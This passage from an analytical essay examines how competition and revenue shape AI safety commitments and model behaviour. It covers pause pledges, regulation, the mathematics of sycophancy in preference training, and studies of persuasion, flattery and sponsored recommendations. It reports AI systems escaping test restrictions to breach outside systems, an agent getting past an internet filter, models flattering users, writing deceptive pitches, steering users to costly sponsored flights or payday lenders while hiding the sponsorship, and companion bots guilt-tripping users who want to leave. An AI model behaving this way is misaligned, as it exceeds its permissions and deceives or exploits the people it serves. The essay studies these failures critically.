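The table has no row for a rival that is close behind and careless, the case in which Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. A conditional promise can still be useful in a stag hunt, because Anthropic can use it to tell a rival that it will hold back if the rival does. But each company also has to know what the other is doing, and Anthropic conceded that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

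Anthropic's reasoning is sound if a lone pause achieves nothing. But in Gan's model of the race, one developer slowing down alone still made a catastrophe less likely. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before the promise had put it at a disadvantage. One would expect this from a company that plans ahead, whether its concern is safety or sales.

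One reply is that the promise was never as firm as people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, points out that earlier versions had always said the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It also acknowledges that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had tied its own hands. Customers, staff and officials who relied on that impression found out how weak the promise was only when Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic has since revised the policy again, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

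In the same month it dropped the pledge, Anthropic lost business over another restraint, its refusal to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump then said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

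This refusal is the best evidence for Winter's side among the cases here. Anthropic kept refusing even though it lost a government customer, and its revenue still grew thirteenfold. The case also suggests that strong private demand let Anthropic afford the loss, and a struggling company might not have held out.

### The training pauses and the shelved release

In July 2026, OpenAI models got past the restrictions on an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI afterwards paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI added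 in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned run of such training on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

During an OpenAI training run, an agent got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). A few days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal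 tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it had permission to do.

Shelving the release was a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it sounds. Selling the model could have cost the company more than holding it back, because businesses would notice if an agent exceeded its permissions on their files, and anyone it harmed would notice too and might sue. The product line also continued. A month later, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi was already waiting for version 6.2.

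The training pauses are somewhat better evidence of restraint, because customers don't see a training run and could not have punished OpenAI for continuing one. But the pauses were short and came after incidents had drawn public attention to the danger. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla that freely downloadable models trail the best closed American ones by just over four months. A two-week pause uses up about an eighth of that lead, and the six months of testing in the earlier example of two developers would use up all of it.

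### Calling for a slowdown while selling shares

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He proposed outside evaluators working within the companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Zvi interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not do the rest by itself.

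The essay has cost Anthropic little so far, since paying for evaluators costs much less than giving up months of sales. Anthropic would give up those sales only if competitors joined in, and the competitors would then lose sales too.

Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering in June and made the papers public on 26 October. They give some idea of how much revenue the company might lose if it slowed down and its rivals didn't. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the company's warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and reports that more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. If that quarter was the third, for which Zvi puts revenue at $16.8 billion, those models brought in more than $13 billion. Anthropic wouldn't lose all of that by releasing nothing for six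 months, because some customers would keep using the older models. But others would switch to rivals, and the same article notes that no company has held the lead for long.

The company also has the kind of slack Winter had in mind. According to Zvi, it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports an operating loss of only $693 million for the first half of the year. The share offering raised roughly another $79 billion. But Anthropic has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Şafak, which is about twice the cash and the new money combined. It can afford a delay of some months, but a long period without growth would leave it unable to pay for computers it has already agreed to rent.

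Mills (2026) argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that going public adds to the pressure, since a company with a huge valuation has to keep offering better models to justify it. Anthropic's founders have limited one form of that pressure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. A Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), objects that public shareholders will have no voice in running the company and must trust the founders to do right by humanity. The objection is fair, but the same arrangement stops impatient shareholders from replacing managers who delay a release.

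The founders have enough votes to stop another company from buying Anthropic, but the company still faces other financial pressures. The founders and many employees own shares, so a falling share price makes them poorer and makes it harder for the company to hire. Anthropic could also go bankrupt if its revenue collapsed.

Investors did not seem to mind the warnings. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November, above the $70 to $78 it had projected, and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. The shares ended their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Buyers may have been content to own a cautious company, or may have expected it not to slow down much. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that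 the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

On the day of the listing, Amodei went further than any of the company's documents by saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message printed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is hard to reconcile with a policy that makes the company's promises to delay depend on competitors. The first real test will come when Anthropic isn't sure a model is safe and a rival is about to release one as good. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, partly to see how the market received Anthropic's, according to Yeni Şafak.

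### Why executives ask for restraint

People who agree about what the companies did still disagree about why their leaders want a slowdown.

Some critics suspect the companies of seeking commercial advantage. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" to ask for pacing just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe warned against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Falling prices support the suspicion of a commercial motive. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% in less than two years, and restricting downloadable models would help any company that sells closed ones. But both critics also said that the companies' fears about safety were genuine, and their complaint is mainly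 about who should write the rules.

Alexander thinks the theory of a corporate plot is plainly false. He points out that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Several employees have given up large shareholdings to leave and issue warnings. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology.

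This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere. It is weaker evidence about any particular proposal, because a person can honestly fear a disaster and still find it easiest to believe in the solution that suits their company. Alchian's argument suggests that competition can also filter founders by what they believe, even if all of them are sincere. If some founders think AI is too dangerous to build and others think it is dangerous but safest in their own hands, only the second group will be running AI companies ten years later.

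*The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026), by the economist Tyler Cowen, draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Each believes that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI and that the world would do best if his own company won. Cowen thinks that they do worry about safety but worry more about losing, and that the lesson to take from them is therefore that "who gets it is the most important thing of all".

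Cowen recommends watching what the companies spend on computing power, which has kept rising despite talk of a pause. Spending is a better test than speeches, but it can mislead because developers use the same chips to serve customers and to train new models, and some of the contracts were signed before the incidents of 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that the leading companies should stop using their computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown. The share of computing power used to develop more capable models would therefore be a better measure than total spending, and companies could publish it. If that share fell while total spending rose, it would count against Cowen's theory.

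### Which of the new rules bind

A rule can change the payoffs so that caution no longer loses money, but only if ignoring it costs more than obeying it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 fails that test because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The audits could still embarrass a careless company if the auditors are independent. Mills notes doubts about their independence, because some evaluators have close ties to the industry and share its funders.

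State laws are binding, and Illinois has one on audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report safety concerns. However, each company writes its own plan and may change it if it publishes the new version with a reason, so a company that dropped a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, would still comply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Another California law that took effect in January lets users sue the operators of companion chatbots that lack certain safeguards, including a procedure for responding to users who talk of suicide.

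Lawsuits might eventually cost more than any of these penalties. Moran mentions a lawsuit by a coalition of advocacy groups that accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. But Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims of the worst disasters therefore could not count on compensation.

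The European Union can impose the largest fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, including by attacking them in tests, secure them against theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is more. Because the percentage applies to the previous year's revenue, the maximum fine can be small relative to a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine in 2026 is about $138 million, little more than a day's revenue at its 2026 rate.

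The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and losing the European market for even a few months would hurt the developer far more than the fine. The same duties apply to every large developer that sells there, so a company that does the required tests won't lose European customers to a rival that legally skips them.

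## How customers' approval enters a model's training

Training on people's feedback generally makes a model more helpful, but if people like flattery, it also teaches the model to flatter. Customers' approval may already have shaped a model's answers by the time regulators can test the finished model.

### From paired answers to a reward

The usual method goes as follows, here with the café owner's plan for a second branch:

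1. The model produces two answers to the same prompt. Version A praises the plan, and version B warns her about the rent.
2. A person marks the answer they prefer. The developer repeats this with many people and thousands of prompts.
3. The developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices. For any prompt and answer, it outputs a single number, the reward.
4. The developer adjusts the original model so that it produces high-reward answers more often. No person has to read these answers, because the reward model scores them.

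The standard formula for step 3 is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If they are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. The difference is the same whether those raters liked A's tone, shared the café owner's optimism or didn't check the rent.

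In step 4, the developer wants high rewards, but not at any cost. The reward model only imitates the raters, and a model trained on nothing else can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The training therefore maximises

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number β sets how strongly the training favors reward. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward).

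### How training amplifies a slight preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the whole procedure.) If the model can give only versions A and B, each unit of β multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The table shows how often the model flatters after training, given how often it did before.

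| Pressure for reward (β) | Started at 50% | Started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 88% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 37% |

Although 40% of raters preferred the warning, only about 2% of café owners would get one at a pressure of 10, because the developer trained the model to earn the highest reward, not to match the split in raters' opinions. Even if raters had split 52 to 48 in favor of flattery, a model that flattered half the time before training would flatter 69% of the time after training at that pressure. A model that almost never flatters before training is much less likely to do so afterward, though hard training can still make it flatter more.

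Training doesn't always make flattery more common, even when a majority of raters favour it. Suppose the model can give ten different warnings and gives each equally often. Raters prefer the flattering answer to nine of them by 60 to 40, but the tenth is so clear and tactful that 99% prefer it to the flattery. The first nine comparisons add 0.36 to flattery's lead in average reward, and the tenth subtracts 0.46. Warnings therefore have the higher average reward, so gentle training makes flattery rarer. A developer can reduce flattery by collecting better examples of disagreement, as well as by looking for raters who don't enjoy being agreed with.

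To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then had a model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less common on the others. So training on preferences can also make a model more honest, if the raters reward honesty.

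The calculation assumes unlimited data from raters and perfect training, which no developer has. The researchers also instructed a model to produce the agreeing answers, so the 30 to 40% applies to the reward models and doesn't measure how often assistants agree with users' mistakes.

### *Moloch's Bargain*

In training, raters usually judge whether an answer is good. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models on whether a message wins a sale, a vote or a like. Their experiment is the most direct attempt so far to show that competition can make a model less honest.

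The researchers used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from the biographies of American candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The researchers instructed the models to be persuasive but to stay true to the source.

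A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, stood in for the audience by playing 20 characters. The published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. For each item, the model being trained wrote two messages, and every character gave its thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then used two training methods:

- In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing message and trained the model to imitate the winner, along with the reasoning that the model had written before it.
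- In text feedback, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what each character had thought of the messages.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions. If training had made no difference, each would have won half the time. Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of the time after either kind of training, while Qwen's barely improved. The trained models won 52 to 55% of the time in the elections task and 52 to 58% in the social media task. El and Zou used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found each kind.

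| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language (elections) | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
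| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the numbers went up, but the paper's abstract makes the results look stronger than they are. Its most dramatic figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024 (1.66% to 4.79%). Llama's rate fell, from about 80 posts to 57, but was still higher than Qwen's. GPT-4o tested for disinformation only by checking whether a message contained numbers that were missing from the source. One post, for example, gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. This test would miss a lie that contained no numbers, and it would flag a true figure that the model happened to know from elsewhere.

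The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised deception by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in harm. The evidence for the 14.0% rise is also weak, because the whole increase comes from one of the three rounds in which GPT-4o checked the pitches. In each of the other two rounds, it flagged 2.54% of the pitches both before and after training.

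El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income, and urban or rural home. Populist language and misrepresentation increased again, by 19% and 18% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The increase in populist language is the most reliable result, because it was larger than the variation in the judge's scores between rounds for both models and both audiences. But populist language, such as a candidate's promise to "fight for the people", isn't necessarily misleading.

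It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from the model getting better at winning over its audience. With the first audience, rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's misrepresentation by more than half, yet its pitches won only 50.1% of the time. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change comes from retraining alone, but El and Zou don't report such a test.

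In 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, human participants said that the trained Llama's description would make them more likely to buy the product, close to the result with simulated buyers. This is good evidence that the training made the descriptions more persuasive. Nobody asked the participants whether the descriptions were accurate, so their choices aren't evidence about deception. The published calculation treats every choice as independent, but the choices came from just 38 people and 49 pairs of descriptions, so the result is less certain than the calculation suggests.

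A real customer who buys a watch case because the pitch promised silicone can return it and leave a bad review if it turns out to be made of something else. The simulated buyers never received the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims, which would weaken the effect. The experiment supports a modest form of Reading 1, that training on what wins customers can make a model's messages somewhat less faithful to the facts. It provides little evidence about Reading 2, because El and Zou looked for harm only in the tasks they had trained the models to do.

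### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT using several rewards at once, based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules of conduct, and whether users like them. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

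OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It hasn't published the numbers, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores the warning 0.3 higher than the flattery, and the thumbs ratings score the flattery 0.4 higher than the warning. If the thumbs ratings count for a fifth of the total, the warning scores 0.16 higher overall. A model that initially flattered 50% of the time and trained at a pressure of 10 would then flatter 17% of the time. If the thumbs ratings count for half, the flattery scores 0.05 higher and the model flatters 62% of the time, even though raters' and users' preferences are the same in both cases.

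Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may also be more biased than paid raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that flattery is rated most highly when the person judging the answer also wrote the prompt, because that person is likely to hold any misconceptions in it. This seems plausible for the café owner, who has already convinced herself to open the second branch, while a stranger paid to compare two answers has no stake in her decision.

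Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. No test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' approval. It finished the release on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission in that statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

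This comes close to the evidence that would support Reading 1, a developer that knows about version B and ships version A. But the testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI describes a mistake about what users' approval meant, not a plan to make more money. OpenAI also withdrew the popular version within days. Users had approved of the model's answers one at a time, but many of them disliked the assistant that resulted. Willison says several journalists had already contacted him about the story, so embarrassment may have hurried the decision.

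OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over such problems even when trial users like the new model. If it keeps this promise, users' approval will no longer be enough to get an update released.

### Flattery and farewells

Users noticed the flattery in the withdrawn update, but ordinary models flatter too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, compared the responses of 11 models with people's. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the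 model again, so a company that trained a model on those ratings would be training it to flatter.

Estimates of how common sycophancy is depend on what researchers count. In *SycEval*, also from 2025, Fanous and colleagues challenged the answers of three leading models and found that the models changed their position in 58% of cases. Most of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. The models gave up a right answer for a wrong one in about 15% of all cases. Giving way to a user who is right may be a sign of the same weakness, but it doesn't harm the user.

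Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a stronger reason to keep people talking. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. Roughly four in ten of the apps' replies used tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

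Those tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so they benefit only a company that values more messages now over keeping subscribers. One of the apps, Flourish, which aims to improve users' wellbeing, didn't use them. The study doesn't show where the behaviour came from. The companies might have trained the models for long conversations or written the tactics into the chatbot's instructions, or the models might have learned them from fiction about clingy partners.

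### Advertising in chatbots

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would start showing ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers to free users and to subscribers on its $8-a-month Go plan. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). By the end of August, the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reported that the ads reached 89 countries in October and that the more expensive plans still had none.

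OpenAI says it labels the ads, keeps them apart from the answers and doesn't let advertising influence what ChatGPT tells people. The evidence for this comes from the company itself. During the first trial, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but users can keep trusting an answer if they don't notice that advertising has influenced it. Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* describes a study in which a chatbot worked ads into its answers. Half of the participants whose answers carried a disclosure still didn't notice any advertising. Many preferred the answers with ads and found them friendlier, although the ads made the chatbot 3 to 4% worse at many tasks. *Ads that Talk Back*, a 2024 paper, found a smaller loss of about 2% on certain tests.

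OpenAI leaves the answer unchanged and adds a matching ad. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes this approach as a way to separate a company's income from the information that users rely on. Other researchers are working on ads inside the text. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) gives the example of an answer about a family trip to New York that moves from attractions to hotels to transport, with a suitable place for a different ad in each part. It also cites the US Federal Trade Commission's policy that an ad is deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent advice.

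Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when the company running them wants the answer itself to favour a sponsor. They set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site, with standing instructions that encouraged them to favour certain airlines but didn't require it. Each user needed a flight, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. When models brought up a sponsored flight, they often didn't disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%.

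On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. That could mean they gave some weight to what the user could afford. But when a predatory lender was a sponsor and relevant to the user's request, GPT-5.1 recommended it 71% of the time, and users who ask about such loans are usually short of money.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two older ones from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and zero respectively. A disposition to serve sponsors would probably not disappear so easily. The models were following a hint from the company until the user gave them a clearer instruction, which favours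 Reading 1 over Reading 2. Users can therefore protect themselves by asking for a table, but someone who doesn't suspect a conflict of interest has no reason to ask.

The replication also shows how easily flaws in the test can distort these measurements. In the first version, the model that judged the answers had too little room to finish its reasoning, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. In another early version, the judge could read the tested model's hidden reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring", so it marked the sponsorship as disclosed to the user. The measured concealment rate was 3%, against about 96% in the original study.

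Maier and colleagues also tested how models instructed to promote payday lenders responded to a user in financial distress. The two OpenAI models were counted as promoting the lenders in all 200 trials, and the other models in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply that contained certain names or phrases, even if it warned against the lender. They estimated from 30 replies that such cases inflated the count by less than 2%, but that sample is too small to establish the figure. The true rate is still very likely high.

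### What each way of charging rewards

Nobody has published a comparison of assistants that differ only in how customers are charged, so the table uses an invented example. It shows what a provider might earn from the café owner with each version of its assistant.

| Way of charging | Version A (praise) | Version B (warning) | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription, $17 profit a month | $340 in total | $243 in total | 95% of A's users renew each month, and 93% of B's |
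| Metered use, $20 per million words | 6 cents | 0.6 cents | A rewrites her plan in 3,000 words, while B's warning takes 300 |
| Advertising, $5 per click | 20 cents | 5 cents | 4% of A's users click on a lender's ad, and 1% of B's |

Version A earns more in every row, but for different reasons, and different things could reverse the result. A subscriber can cancel once she finds out that the advice was bad. Raising the monthly renewal rate by two percentage points makes a customer worth 40% more, so a subscription also strongly rewards honesty that customers come to appreciate. Under metered use, the customer may object to the higher bill. Advertising has the weakest correction, because the lender pays for the click long before anyone knows whether the second branch will succeed, and the café owner has no bill to complain about.

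Keeping ads separate from answers prevents an advertiser from buying a kinder answer, but it wouldn't remove the difference in the last row, because the answer still affects what the café owner wants to do next. If the assistant has just advised her to wait, she has little use for a loan. The example is plausible, since OpenAI reports that advertisers in most of its ad campaigns now pay per click or bid for particular outcomes.

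The incentive to earn ad revenue changes the model only if the company uses that revenue, or something that rises with it, to choose between versions. In 2025, OpenAI looked at "usage patterns," among other results, when it tested a new version on a small number of users. To check whether advertising influences ChatGPT, an outside auditor would have to examine how OpenAI chooses between versions as well as ChatGPT's answers.

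For now, advertising brings in little per user. A billion dollars a year spread over more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar each, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. But OpenAI is also testing business-sponsored agents with some advertisers, according to Geo News. If a sponsor pays for the agent a user is talking to, it becomes much harder to separate the ad from the answer.

### Written rules and business customers

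A developer can reduce its dependence on approval by training the model on written rules. Anthropic introduced one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model compares two answers against a list of principles, and its choices replace some of the human ratings. A principle such as "don't praise a plan without checking the figures" would favour version B even if most users prefer A. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, because the rules needn't reflect the raters' biases.

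However, other rewards can outweigh the reward for following rules. OpenAI already had rules discouraging sycophancy, and rewarded its models for following them, when it released the flattering update. The model that applies the rules may also have learned from human ratings to be agreeable, and the company that writes the rules has commercial interests.

A more targeted method is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's mistake. In the example with two answers, subtracting 0.41 from the flattering answer's reward would cancel its lead, and training would leave the model unchanged. Shapira and colleagues proved that a correction of this form changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, and intensive training could teach the model to flatter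 in ways the detector misses.

When a task has a right answer, the developer can train the model with automatic checks instead of people's opinions. Businesses often buy AI for such tasks, and they have reason to pay for accuracy. Suppose a company uses a model to process invoices, and each error costs 5 dollars to fix. A model that charges 2 cents an invoice and gets 3% wrong costs 17 cents an invoice once the errors are fixed. One that charges 5 cents and gets 1% wrong costs 10 cents, so the company should choose it even at two and a half times the price. The company's accountants will find the errors within weeks.

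But businesses pay for accuracy only where mistakes cost them money. A travel site that earns a commission on expensive flights may prefer an assistant that recommends them, and a shop may prefer the pitches that El and Zou's training produced. A model's provider can refuse to help with such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job that used campaign speeches but accepted the ones for sales pitches and social media posts.

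## How people and AI systems behave when placed in markets

Training a model on what customers buy can make its messages somewhat less accurate. An AI agent may also spend months buying, selling and setting prices after training. If that work made it more self-interested, Reading 2 would hold even for carefully trained models. People have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether trade makes humans more self-interested.

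### Whether trade improves or corrupts people

In *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1982) set out both sides of the dispute. Montesquieu wrote that wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle, and many of his contemporaries agreed. Hirschman found that few of them explained how this worked. The fullest account he knew of was in Samuel Ricard's book on commerce, first published in 1704. Ricard argued that a merchant learns to be honest, prudent and careful about what he says because he depends on credit. He added that the merchant avoids vice, or at least looks decent enough to protect his credit. Looking decent is different from becoming honest, because a merchant who only wants to protect his credit might keep a lost purse when nobody was looking.

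Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels thought commerce dissolves love, family and patriotism. In the 1970s the economist Fred Hirsch argued that markets need truthfulness, trust and restraint, which people inherited from older and more religious societies, and that pursuing individual advantage wears them away.

Hirschman concluded that both sides were probably right, just as a firm can have income and expenses at the same time. Trading teaches people to calculate, but it also gives them practice in trusting strangers. He pointed out that they get this practice only in markets where people haggle, complain and deal with each other repeatedly. In the ideal market of economic theory, anonymous buyers and sellers accept the going price and need never meet again.

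### Mice for money

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested the question on students in Bonn. Participants watched a video of mice being gassed, then made decisions that determined whether a real mouse lived. The mice were left over from animal experiments and would otherwise have died. The researchers bought and cared for the mice that participants saved.

In one experiment, some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros or save a mouse, and 46% took the money. Others bargained in pairs for ten rounds over how to split 20 euros, knowing that a deal would kill the mouse. Of the 36 sellers in these pairs, 72% were willing to accept 10 euros or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% of sellers were willing to do so, and The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reported that the average price of a mouse's life fell to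 5.10 euros.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, objected that Falk and Szech had applied the label "market" to the wrong group. A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces a fixed price and decides alone, like the participants who were offered 10 euros. The complaint about the label is fair, but the two groups still behaved differently. Breyer and Weimann's count of dead mice is harder to dismiss, since about 46% died when people decided alone and 48% when they bargained in pairs.

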